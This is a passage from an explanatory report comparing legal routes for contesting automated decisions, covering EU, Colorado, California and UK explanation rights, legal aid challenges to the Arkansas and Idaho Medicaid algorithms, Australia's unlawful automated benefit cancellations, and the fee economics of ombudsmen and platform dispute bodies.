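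More than five years passed between the final Austrian decision and the Luxembourg judgment. The phone contract would have cost CK €640 over those 64 months. One lawyer represented her before the Court of Justice and four represented the company, and three governments and the European Commission also submitted observations. Nobody who compared the likely gain with the cost, as in the €600 example, would have gone through this for a phone contract. She must have cared about something else or had help with the expense.

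Even then, CK had won only the principle. The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, so the case went back to Vienna, where the court also had to decide who would pay her costs. But the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), points out that the ruling binds every EU court that faces a similar issue. CK's persistence was therefore a public good, because the next refused customer can cite her case in a first letter. That customer may still need a regulator or a court if the company doesn't reply.

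### The EU's AI Act

The GDPR right that CK used is aimed at decisions made solely by automated means. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 also covers systems that help a human decide. Most of its duties apply to systems it classes as "high-risk", which include software for judging job applicants, borrowers, benefit claimants and visa applicants.

Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to give the deployer instructions that the deployer can understand. They must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and known limits, the input data it needs and how staff should oversee it. Where applicable, they must also include information that helps the deployer interpret and explain the output. The instructions are written for professionals, and the Act gives the affected person no right to demand them from the deployer.

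Under Article 86 she can get "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the part the AI system played in her case and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Another article requires the deployer to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them, so she should at least know that one was used. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR.

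Getting an explanation does not entitle her to have the decision reviewed. If the deployer ignores her, she can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems. But Article 86 is not on the Act's list of breaches that carry standard fines, so the penalty depends on each country's rules.

The two articles depend on each other. A bank that bought its credit model can tell a customer what its own staff did, but it needs the developer's instructions to say what the model did.

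In 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation that postponed many of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027. It also softened companies' duty to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it, although those staff would have to write the explanations. Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties, and the European Commission's original proposal for the amendment did not postpone it. Under that draft, the right began in August 2026, so a deployer could owe a customer an explanation 16 months before its supplier has to give it the information to write one. The deployer could also argue that it owes nothing yet, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were themselves postponed. Until a court or regulator settles this, an affected person has a stronger claim under the GDPR, if the decision about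 her was automated enough.

A separate Commission proposal of November 2025 would make it easier to justify a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made it. It would also let organisations refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Deployers do receive some vexatious requests, and answering them costs money. But most people who contest a decision want their data to win a dispute about a loan or a job, and a company could call that abuse. If regulators agreed, customers would lose the cheapest way of seeing what a company has recorded about them.

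### Colorado's two acts

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers had to assess the impact of their systems every year and show the attorney general the results on request. When a system contributed substantially to a refusal, the deployer had to tell the person the principal reasons, even if she didn't ask, and let her appeal to a human where technically feasible.

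None of this ever applied. The legislature postponed the act and then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). From 1 January 2027, the replacement covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public services if an automated system "materially influences" them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) divides the work roughly as follows.

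The developer has to give the deployer documentation on the system's uses, training data and limits. The deployer must tell people about the system before using it, and a prominent link or sign is enough. If the decision is a refusal or sets markedly worse terms, the deployer has 30 days to send the affected person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it, with instructions for finding out more. She has to request the system's name and developer and the types and sources of data it used. She can also ask for her data, correct factual mistakes in it, and have a person reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

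Deployers no longer have a duty to assess impact, so they don't have to look for discrimination in advance or leave a record that the attorney general could read. Discrimination is still illegal, and people can sue over it under older laws, but the work of finding it now falls on whoever suspects it, and that person has far less information. The notice required by the statute also no longer has to include the principal reasons. Someone who receives only the statutory minimum could learn that "an automated score contributed to this decision" without learning what had lowered the score.

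The new act excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review, so it probably wouldn't cover the generative AI in a letter like Kémy Adé's if the software only summarised. It also excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and involve no machine learning. Health insurers are largely exempt as long as they follow other rules, so the act would do little for a patient with a refusal like the ones Cigna sent.

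Only the attorney general can enforce the act. An affected person cannot sue a deployer for sending a vague notice or none, and the act sets up no ombudsman or other body to hear her dispute. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before acting, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days a week. That is very little time to supervise seven fields of decision-making across a state, though the budget may grow because the act is in force for only half of that year. New York City's hiring-audit law also had a single enforcer, with poor results.

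### What the Colorado rules may add

The act leaves much of the detail to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The first draft, from August 2026, would restore some of what the repeal removed. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require notices to give the principal reasons for the outcome. Citing "internal standards or policies" would be too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. If the reason was a score, the notice would have to include the score and the personal data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant has to pay a larger deposit because software gave her a risk score of 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score.

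A notice like that shows the tenant where to look, but it may not show what the landlord believes about her rental history, such as an eviction that was really someone else's. She has to ask for her data to find that out. The draft would also require notices to be available in the languages the company normally uses with its customers. That would help a Spanish speaker whose bank already serves her in Spanish, but not someone whose language the company has never used.

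The department published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on the 26th. Business groups asked for more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while the privacy organisation EPIC and two other groups pressed for stronger rules. Kerry Thornhill argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that inviting people to appeal achieves little unless they can identify the grounds for the decision and investigate them. She wants deployers to record what their human reviewers actually considered.

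The most detailed objections come from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that the department has published no estimate of what compliance would cost. This is a fair criticism, since it is hard to know whether a notice is worth its price if nobody has worked out the price. Several of the Chamber's other requests would move work back to the affected person:

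- The October draft would make deployers name the sources of their data, such as a particular data broker. The Chamber would prefer categories such as "public records", and argues that the act's reference to "types, categories, and sources" would be redundant otherwise. But the category of a piece of data and the company that supplied it are different facts, and a tenant with a false eviction on file needs to know which company to contact.
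- It wants deployers to reveal the kinds of data behind a score without the score itself, because competitors or fraudsters could use scores to reconstruct the model. One person's score reveals very little of a model, though thousands of people pooling theirs might reveal more. CK could show that something was wrong only because she had a score to set against the refusal.
- When other companies hold the relevant data, the draft gives the deployer 15 days to send the person a list of them. The Chamber asks for 45. Added to the 30 days allowed for the notice, that could mean a wait of 75 days for someone who replies at once, by which time the landlord will have let the flat to someone else.

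The Chamber also objects to the October draft's presumption that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the outcome was consistent with it. The Chamber is right that a careful reviewer may agree with the software for independent reasons, but the deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence from the time, such as a record that the reviewer examined the underlying information. Without the presumption, someone else would have to prove what the reviewer was thinking. The deployer can keep that evidence far more easily than anyone else can reconstruct it, so Calabresi's argument favours the presumption.

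The act's definition of human review requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers the available primary evidence, has enough information to understand the system's output, and does not simply default to it. The Chamber maintains that the act requires only the training and the authority to override.

It is unclear how much of this will survive. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office must consider every comment it received before the hearing closed. Businesses will have at most a few weeks between the final rules and the start date. The AI company xAI also challenged the 2024 act in court in April 2026, and Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended as a result. Colorado has since replaced that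 act, so the suspension may not last. The attorney general's office seems to expect to enforce the new act, since it told businesses that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt.

### California and the United Kingdom

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer systems. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if someone who understands the output analyses it with other relevant information and has the power to change the decision. The rules also exempt businesses with less than about $28 million in annual revenue that don't handle or sell a lot of personal data, whereas Colorado has no exemption based on size.

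The businesses that California covers have to write more, and earlier. Before they use the software on someone's data, they must tell her which kinds of information affect the output, what role humans play and what happens if she opts out. Few people are likely to study this while applying for a flat. After the decision, she can request the system's purpose, its output about her and the parameters that produced that output. In many cases the business must also let her opt out of the software or appeal to a human with the authority to reverse the result. The appeal seems more valuable than the opt-out, because she can use it after a refusal and doesn't have to judge the software in advance. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce these rules, and she cannot sue over a breach.

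The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions that the country had inherited from the EU. Organisations may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in most cases, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must give the person information about the decision, let her respond to it, and provide a human to intervene if she contests it. The act does not prescribe how detailed the information must be, although ministers can add requirements. Judgments the Court of Justice gave after Brexit do not bind British courts, though those courts may still find the reasoning in CK's case persuasive. A person in the UK who receives only a formula might therefore have to argue again that it is not an adequate explanation.

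### The four answers compared

| Law | Who must write | In what form | Who must ask | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | The deployer, or the company that produced a decisive score | A concise, intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied | The affected person, for an explanation of her own case | Data protection authorities, and she can sue |
| EU, AI Act, Article 13 | The developer | Instructions that the deployer can understand | Nobody | National authorities |
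| EU, AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The affected person | National authorities, with penalties that depend on the country |
| Colorado, 2024 act (never applied) | The deployer | Principal reasons for the decision, and a yearly impact assessment for the deployer's own files | Nobody for the reasons, the affected person for an appeal | The attorney general |
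| Colorado, SB 26-189 | The deployer, using the developer's documentation | A plain-language notice within 30 days | The affected person, for further detail, her data and human review | The attorney general |
| California | Businesses above a certain size or with a lot of personal data | A detailed notice before use, and an explanation afterwards | The affected person, for the explanation and for an opt-out or appeal | The privacy agency and the attorney general |
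| United Kingdom, 2025 act | Organisations that decide without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, with no set level of detail | The affected person, for human intervention | The data protection regulator, and she can sue |

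## Legal aid lawyers

Most of the rights in these laws begin with the affected person asking for something. Legal aid lawyers, who represent people on low incomes free of charge in civil disputes, can ask for her. They can also see that a dozen other people got the same letter in the same month. In the United States, they have been taking automated benefit systems apart for over a decade, and a case usually involves five jobs:

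1. They notice a pattern, such as a run of calls about the same sudden cut.
2. They get the rules and records, by letter, through freedom of information law, or by suing and having a judge order the agency to disclose them.
3. They find an expert if the records are too technical for them.
4. They choose a legal theory, meaning the particular law they will accuse the agency of breaking.
5. They try to turn one client's case into a remedy for everyone affected.

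### Home care in Arkansas

Medicaid pays for carers to help elderly and disabled people at home. In Arkansas, about 8,000 people were getting this help in 2016. Until then, a nurse had assessed each of them and recommended up to eight hours of care a day. The state replaced the nurse's judgement with an algorithm that allowed most people no more than five (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report*, 2019). A nurse still visited, but to ask 286 set questions. Software then sorted the person into a level of need, and each level came with a standard number of hours, according to a *Guardian* article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

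About 4,000 people faced cuts to their home care. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, faced a cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and Ethel Jacobs, who was about 90 and had Alzheimer's disease, faced a cut from 46 to 35. Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, who led the challenge, writes in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that some people were left lying in their own waste or got bedsores because nobody came to turn them.

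The lawyers first appealed for each client, which put the cuts on hold. In May 2016 they also sued in federal court for Ledgerwood and Jacobs. A month later Ledgerwood won his appeal because the state had not explained the cut properly, so he dropped out of the lawsuit. Because a win for one client can end a case that might have helped the others, Jacobs's son then gave up her appeal to keep the suit alive, as Davis reports in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

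The lawsuit gave the lawyers access to the system. They found that the vendor had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, an error that lowered the hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup (2020). The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) reports that the assessment did not pick up the two conditions and that the software separately contained coding errors. Recipients could not have found either fault from the letters about their own hours.

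After a three-day trial in October 2016, the judge ruled that the state could not cut Jacobs's hours until it sent a notice that adequately explained why. She died 11 days later. The judge had rejected the core of the case, a claim that the state's standards were too unclear to satisfy the constitution, so the state could keep using the algorithm if its notices adequately explained any cuts.

So the lawyers changed their legal argument. In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court, arguing that the department had not given the public proper notice before adopting the algorithm, which they said had cut their hours by 43% on average. A judge paused the cuts for the seven, and the state's highest court upheld his order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018 the judge barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted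 it lawfully (Associated Press, 2018).

That order alone would not have ended the algorithm's use, since the department could go back and follow the procedure. Neither suit was a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in their position, so De Liban's team had also worked hard on publicity. They held workshops across the state, broadcast them on Facebook for people who could not travel, and made videos of clients' lives that at least 30,000 people saw. A local television journalist produced a three-part series. De Liban credits the coverage with forcing the state to fix errors and turning legislators against the system, which they eventually told the department to drop. He is judging his own campaign, but the legislature's involvement suggests that the publicity mattered.

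The department had meanwhile brought the algorithm back under an emergency rule, and the state's highest court overturned a contempt order against it for doing so. The department did have a real difficulty, since a federal Medicaid official had told it, according to the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette*, that a method based on nurses' discretion would not get approval. De Liban replied that the official had been answering a slanted letter.

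The next system, from 2019, classified about 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible, although neither the criteria nor their health had changed. Many lost their care before they could appeal, although Legal Aid had told the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. Three clients sued several officials and settled for $460,000, including lawyers' fees and costs. The settlement, which Legal Aid of Arkansas describes in *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023), also required the department to improve the programme for the roughly 11,000 people then in it.

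### Unemployment benefits in Arkansas

In late 2020, the same office began getting desperate calls from people whose unemployment benefits had stopped or never started. The state had told a reporter that it was using an algorithm on claims. Trevor Hawkins, one of the lawyers, describes what followed in Eubanks (2022), *How a Small Legal Aid Team Took on Algorithmic Black Boxing*.

A first records request produced the vendor's contract. In October the lawyers asked for every record since March that contained the word "algorithm". The agency stalled, so the lawyers sued, and a judge ordered it to start handing over tens of thousands of pages. Some were entirely blacked out. The agency said it could keep its methods secret because it was acting as a law enforcement body when it looked for fraud. It also argued that disclosure would give dishonest claimants a competitive advantage over honest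 ones.

In June 2022, 20 months after the request, the Arkansas Supreme Court rejected both arguments and ordered disclosure, by five votes to two according to *Unemployment Benefits ID Checks*. Many of the people who had called in late 2020 got no money until late 2021, and some gave up. The ruling will help the next group of claimants in Arkansas much more than it helped those callers. An AI assistant might now help a lawyer read tens of thousands of pages faster, but getting the agency to release them took most of the 20 months.

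### The Idaho spreadsheet

Idaho sets a yearly budget for each adult with a developmental disability who gets care at home through Medicaid. Around 2012 many budgets dropped sharply. One man's went from $52,000 to $34,000, and the state's assessor noted that fewer services would make him less independent. Ritchie Eppink, then a legal aid lawyer, wrote to ask how the state had calculated the figures, and its attorneys answered that the method was a trade secret. He describes this in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023), given to a US Senate committee.

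Thirteen people sued, and within weeks a federal judge ordered the state to disclose the method. It was an Excel spreadsheet with formulas in hidden cells. For one woman, it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made similar adjustments for her other needs.

The lawyers could see from the spreadsheet how the state had calculated each budget, but not why her age should reduce hers by $3,190.68. They questioned officials under oath, and each referred them to a colleague, until the referrals led back to someone they had already questioned. So they hired a statistician, a specialist in allocating Medicaid money, and an expert on developmental disability.

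In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, its 2016 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho set out what was wrong:

- The state had started with 3,512 past records and built the tool on 733 of them, because so many were incomplete or plainly wrong. One listed a budget of $24 million.
- A populous region was underrepresented in the data.
- By the state's own estimate, the tool set too low a budget for up to 15% of people.
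- When staff had still reviewed the tool's figures, they had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered.

The judge held that the tool was unreliable enough to violate due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes something away. The state had also refused to let people use the assessor's scoring booklet at appeal hearings, although a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice and none could manage an appeal alone. The state said families and care teams would help, but it didn't pay them to. The judge ordered the state to ensure everyone had a suitable representative before it confirmed a cut. Medicaid now trains and pays representatives to help with appeals, so the state bears some of the cost it had left to volunteers.

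Unlike the Arkansas suits, this was a class action, covering some 3,600 people. The settlement keeps each person's budget at its highest level since July 2011 until the state has a fair tool. The state still doesn't have one. It missed a June 2022 deadline, and the judge held it in contempt in March 2025. *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), a paper presented to the Idaho Legislature, says the department has had to go "back to square one".

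### What the cases cost

| Case | Recorded work | Time | What the state paid towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care, federal court | About 758 lawyer hours claimed, and $8,007 for depositions | May 2016 to July 2017 | $83,787 |
| Arkansas home care, state court | Not known | January 2017 to May 2018 | Not known |
| Arkansas unemployment records | Not known | October 2020 to June 2022 | Not known |
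| Idaho, up to the settlement | Over 2,000 lawyer and paralegal hours, and over $40,000 for experts | January 2012 to January 2017 | At least $400,716 |
| Idaho, enforcing the deadline | 338 lawyer hours | Deadline set December 2020, fees awarded August 2021 | $115,380 |

Two thousand hours is about a year of full-time work. The known costs of the Idaho case up to the settlement were about $440,000, far more than any client could sensibly have spent to reverse an $18,000 cut. No single claimant therefore has reason to look for this kind of fault. Spread over 3,600 people, the costs come to about $122 each.

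The figures leave out the states' own legal bills and the cases that lawyers looked into and turned down. Nobody seems to have counted the hours that went into workshops and videos, or what clients and their families spent.

### Who pays

Public grants pay for much of this work. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which helps people with incomes up to twice the federal poverty level, gets most of its money from the federal government. Since 1996 Congress has barred organisations funded by the Legal Services Corporation, the main federal funder of civil legal aid, from bringing class actions. That may be why De Liban's cases covered only named clients, and why the Idaho case, which began in a legal aid office, continued under the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, a charity. Three outside law firms have also worked on the Idaho case, according to the ACLU of Idaho.

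In England and Wales, a 2012 act removed most welfare benefits advice from legal aid, leaving mainly appeals on points of law and judicial review. A legal aid lawyer there is therefore unlikely to take the first dozen calls.

American civil rights law also lets a court order a losing agency to pay the winners' reasonable legal fees, which is called fee-shifting. This puts the cost on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. Idaho paid about $516,000 in its opponents' fees over faults that experts had found for $40,000 to $50,000, and the state already had the data. In an interview with Stanley (2017) for *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, Eppink said he doubted that agencies would spend money on testing unless litigation made them bear the cost of not testing.

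But fee-shifting pays lawyers late, and only if they win. The Idaho lawyers worked for four years before their first award. Fee-shifting also may not cover the work of understanding the system. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2017), the Arkansas judge halved the $151,560 fee request, mainly because Jacobs had lost her core claim. Ten percentage points of the cut were for work he considered unnecessary in hindsight, including some from before the suit, when a lawyer finds out whether there is a case. Idaho tried to exclude the hours spent investigating its budget tool, but the judge there refused because the winning arguments had depended on understanding it.

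Expert fees may be the hardest expense to recover. The 2016 Idaho award included only $481.46 in costs, so it can't have covered them. Lawyers aren't automatically paid for checking that the agency keeps its promises, either. The Idaho settlement left each side to pay for its own ordinary monitoring, though in 2025 the judge made the state pay for one year of it as compensation for a delay. Going back to court is also risky because the settlement lets either side claim fees. In 2021 the state asked for roughly $99,000 from the disabled people who had sued it, but the court refused (*K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2021).

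The money comes from the state's budget, which also weakens the incentive. De Liban told Eubanks that agency heads and vendors suffer no personal loss when a system goes wrong, and that he wanted to challenge the immunity that protects officials from paying damages.

### Whether the lawyers need technical training

Legal aid lawyers arguably don't have to understand the AI systems they challenge. Eppink's first letter took no expertise, and he calls it naive. The Arkansas state court had to decide whether the department had given the public proper notice, and in the unemployment case the main question was whether a benefits office is a law enforcement agency. A lawyer who knows benefits law could succeed in all three without understanding any code.

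But winning on notice does not change the algorithm. Elizabeth Edwards of the National Health Law Program told the workshop behind Richardson and colleagues' report that some judges avoid examining the tools and rule only on the notices, which does nothing about wrong decisions that people don't appeal. In Idaho, the court struck down the formula itself based on the experts' analysis. In Houston, where a teachers' union challenged software that rated its members, the vendor let the union's expert see the system only under tight restrictions. The expert concluded that the system was uninterpretable, which became evidence that the teachers could not get a fair hearing.

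Of these rulings, only the one with the most technical evidence behind it rejected a formula because of its content. The comparison doesn't prove that experts made the difference, though. The Arkansas plaintiffs lost their constitutional claim under a different judge, and their lawyers had about four months to prepare, while the Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers had four years.

Lawyers probably need enough training to know what to ask for and when to call in an expert. ACLU lawyers sat on the group that compared three possible replacements for the Idaho tool. According to the court's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), nobody foresaw that the publisher of the chosen assessment would refuse to let recipients see its manual, which it sells for $130. The lawyers didn't ask for a copy until 2021. After the court ruled that the state couldn't keep the manual secret, the publisher pulled out and the state had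 to start again. Eppink blames the department for picking another black box, but the judge thought its choice had been reasonable. Either way, asking whether recipients could see the manual before choosing the assessment might have saved years.

### Sharing the work

After one lawyer wins a case, the next can win a similar one more cheaply. In 2017 Disability Rights Oregon sued over sudden cuts to people's hours in Oregon and discovered that the state had simply programmed a 30% reduction into its assessment tool. Faced with the earlier Idaho ruling, Oregon quickly agreed to restore everyone's hours.

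The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub tries to make this happen more often. Legal Aid of Arkansas, the National Health Law Program and Upturn, a research and advocacy group, launched it in 2022 with case studies and strategies for stopping cuts already under way. It also offers advocates free technical help, according to Upturn's *Calculated Need*. De Liban now runs TechTonic Justice, a newer non-profit that partners with the Hub. These groups can give a lawyer material to start from and point her to technologists, but she still has to find the time to bring the case.

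Legal aid lawyers have too little time. Eppink told the Senate it was a "lucky coincidence" that his clients reached him when he had time for them. In Idaho, 859 people had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. If each needed ten hours of help with an appeal, that would take 8,590 hours, over four times what the class action took to reach a settlement. Budgets are also set again every year. Suing over the whole system is a far better use of a few lawyers' time, but someone else then has to help each client individually.

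From January 2027, new federal rules will require many people on Medicaid to report that they are working or lose their insurance. The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *A Technical Guide for States to Reduce Procedural Terminations* (2026) predicts that millions will lose coverage and that millions more will be at risk from red tape and administrative errors, depending on how states carry out the law. De Liban's win in Arkansas does not extend to these rules, and The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* points out that one lawyer cannot keep pace with a nationwide rollout. The Hub wrote its guide to help state agencies prevent some of the errors before anyone had to sue.

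## Ombudsmen and other help paid for by the regulated organisation

After a lawsuit over a whole system, each claimant still needs someone to look at her own file, and an ombudsman can do that. Ombudsmen are independent offices that investigate complaints against organisations such as government departments, banks or law firms, usually at no charge to the complainant. Taxpayers fund most ombudsmen that cover government, while firms usually fund those that cover their industry.

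In court, a claimant has to name the rule that the other side broke and prove the facts. An ombudsman will start from a plain statement of the problem, such as "my insurer refused my claim and I don't understand why." Staff then ask the insurer for its records, find the relevant rules and judge the outcome. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service handles about 200,000 disputes a year this way between financial firms and their customers. It asks whether the firm acted fairly and reasonably, which is a broader question than whether it broke the law. Its *Evolving our funding model* (2025) explains that a final decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, and that a customer who rejects it can still sue, so she risks little except her time by complaining.

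### What the complainant still has to do

If a free ombudsman cut the work of contesting the invented €600 refusal from ten hours to three, the claimant's costs, including the strain, would fall from €350 to €210. She would then complain if she thought her chance of winning was above 35%, rather than about 58%.

She still has to notice that something may be wrong and find out that the ombudsman exists. She must usually complain to the organisation first, and a British financial firm normally has eight weeks to give its final answer. Then she has to wait for the ombudsman. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Our 2026/27 Plans and Budget* sets a target of resolving half of complaints within three months and 80% within six, excluding a large backlog of car finance complaints. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, is further behind. It expects 21,210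 new complaints in 2027–28 and can resolve about 15,500 (Rose, 2026, *'Polluter pays' means profession set to pay less for LeO*). So an ombudsman removes most of the learning cost and much of the compliance cost, but the wait can prolong the strain.

### Cancelled benefits in Australia

Australian job seekers have to attend appointments and look for work in return for their benefits. A set of rules and software called the Targeted Compliance Framework tracks whether they do, and can stop their payments. A 2022 change in the law let officials decide not to cancel payments, but nobody updated the software to match. It automatically cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025).

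Each of these people could see that the money had stopped. To know that the cancellation was unlawful, they would have had to know that the law required someone to consider their case and that nobody had. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates Australian federal agencies, could examine the law and the software together:

- In March 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) received draft advice that it might be acting contrary to the law. The cancellations continued until July.
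- On 4 February 2025 the ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating whether the cancellations were lawful, fair and reasonable. He widened the investigation on 6 June, as he announced in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman update on investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).
- On 6 August he published the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), which found the cancellations unlawful. The department accepted all his recommendations the same day, in DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025).
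- A second report followed on 9 December. The department accepted the recommendations that applied to it, and DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) notes that it shares responsibility for some of them with Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits.

Anderson concluded that the department appeared to have passed the risk of its legal doubts on to job seekers. He thought it should have acted as soon as it had the draft advice, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*.

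The ombudsman published his findings six months after opening the investigation, whereas the Idaho lawyers worked for four years before they won. But his findings came more than three years after the first unlawful cancellation, even though advocacy groups had warned about the system since it began. He investigated the whole system, while a single job seeker who complained would probably have learned only about her own file unless the investigator suspected a wider fault. An ombudsman of this kind can recommend changes but not order them, and the agencies pay nothing extra when more people complain.

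### Charging by the case

British financial firms pay more when more people complain. All of them pay the Financial Ombudsman Service an annual levy, which in 2025 ranged from about £45 for a small adviser to over £1 million for a high-street bank. The levy should raise £86 million in 2026/27. A firm also pays £680 for each complaint the service handles, whether the firm wins or loses. The average case costs the service £991.

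The fee can make settling cheaper than being right. Suppose a customer wants £400 and the insurer is sure that it owes her nothing. If she goes to the ombudsman, the insurer will pay £680 to win, so it saves money by giving her the £400 first. More generally, if she wants an amount *D* and has a chance *q* of winning, defending the complaint costs the firm *q* × *D* + 680 on average. Paying her in full is cheaper if

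*D* < 680 ÷ (1 − *q*)

The sums are slightly different for complaints brought by a paid representative, because the firm's fee drops to £500 if it wins.

| Customer's chance of winning | Firm should pay in full below | With a paid representative |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | £680 | £500 |
| 25% | £907 | £727 |
| 50% | £1,360 | £1,180 |
| 75% | £2,720 | £2,540 |

These figures leave out the firm's staff time, which would raise them all. To avoid the fee, the firm has to settle before the complaint reaches the ombudsman, because it currently owes the full amount even if it makes an acceptable offer in the first two weeks of an investigation.

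Most firms have less reason to settle than the table suggests. Firms don't pay the first £2,000 of fees each year, which covers almost three complaints. Under a similar allowance in 2024/25, seven in ten of the firms that customers complained about paid no case fee. Many customers also never go to the ombudsman after a firm rejects their complaint. If only one in five does, and the firm has an even chance of losing, paying a complaint in full saves the firm money only when the complaint is for less than about £150.

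The fee does even less to prevent wrong refusals. In the earlier example, wrong refusals were profitable for the deployer until two thirds of people appealed. With the same figures in pounds and a £680 fee on every appeal, they stay profitable until 38% appeal. At the 5% appeal rate that Cigna expected, each wrong refusal would cost the firm £79 on average, compared with the £600 it avoided paying. A case fee rewards firms for handling complaints well. To make them refuse correctly, a regulator would need to charge for errors found in a random sample of refusals, including uncontested ones.

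Critics of such fees worry that firms will pay people who have no case. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has raised this concern about the Legal Ombudsman's planned fees of £200 for a complaint resolved early, £750 after an investigation and £1,500 after a final decision. But lawyers will owe nothing if they took all reasonable steps to resolve the complaint and then win or have it dismissed. If a complaint would go to a final decision, a lawyer who has a 10% chance of losing, and is confident of the waiver if she wins, saves money on average by paying the claim in full beforehand only if it is below about £167. If she is sure to win but expects an even chance of being denied the waiver, the threshold is £750. The Law Society's objection therefore depends on how predictable the waiver is. It also matters less if most complaints are sound, and the Legal Ombudsman found poor service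 in 72% of those it investigated in 2025–26.

The Financial Ombudsman Service has tried to discourage weak claims by charging customers' paid representatives as well as firms. These representatives, who can take up to 30% of a customer's compensation, now owe £260 for a complaint that fails and £80 for one that succeeds, once they have used up a £2,000 allowance. Charities and relatives who help someone complain pay nothing. The service expects 13,500 represented complaints in 2026/27, down from 38,200 the year before. Firms welcomed the fall, while some consumer groups feared that vulnerable people were losing help.

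From 2027/28 the service hopes to charge firms less for complaints that end early. Some respondents to an earlier consultation feared that customers could use a high fee for a final decision as a threat, so the service proposed a single fee for every case that goes past the first assessment.

### Disputes with social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to pay for outside review, but the reviewers have much less power because their decisions do not bind the platforms. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, often by automated means, the user can appeal to the platform and can also go to a certified private dispute body. The platform pays most of the cost, and the user pays little or nothing.

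Very few disputes reach the outside bodies. According to European Commission figures in Pingen (2026), *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems. The platforms reversed about 30% and upheld roughly 115 million. The Commission counted just over 1,800 cases at the outside bodies. Even if it missed nine in ten of their cases, they would have reviewed only about one in 6,000 of the upheld decisions.

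Appeals Centre Europe, one of nine such bodies, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, of which only about 3,300 fell within its scope, and issued about 1,500 decisions, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). So about two thirds of the disputes came from people who had found the right kind of body but brought something it could not consider. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, an account from inside the centre published by Tech Policy Press, acknowledges that when the first bodies opened, most people in the EU did not know they existed.

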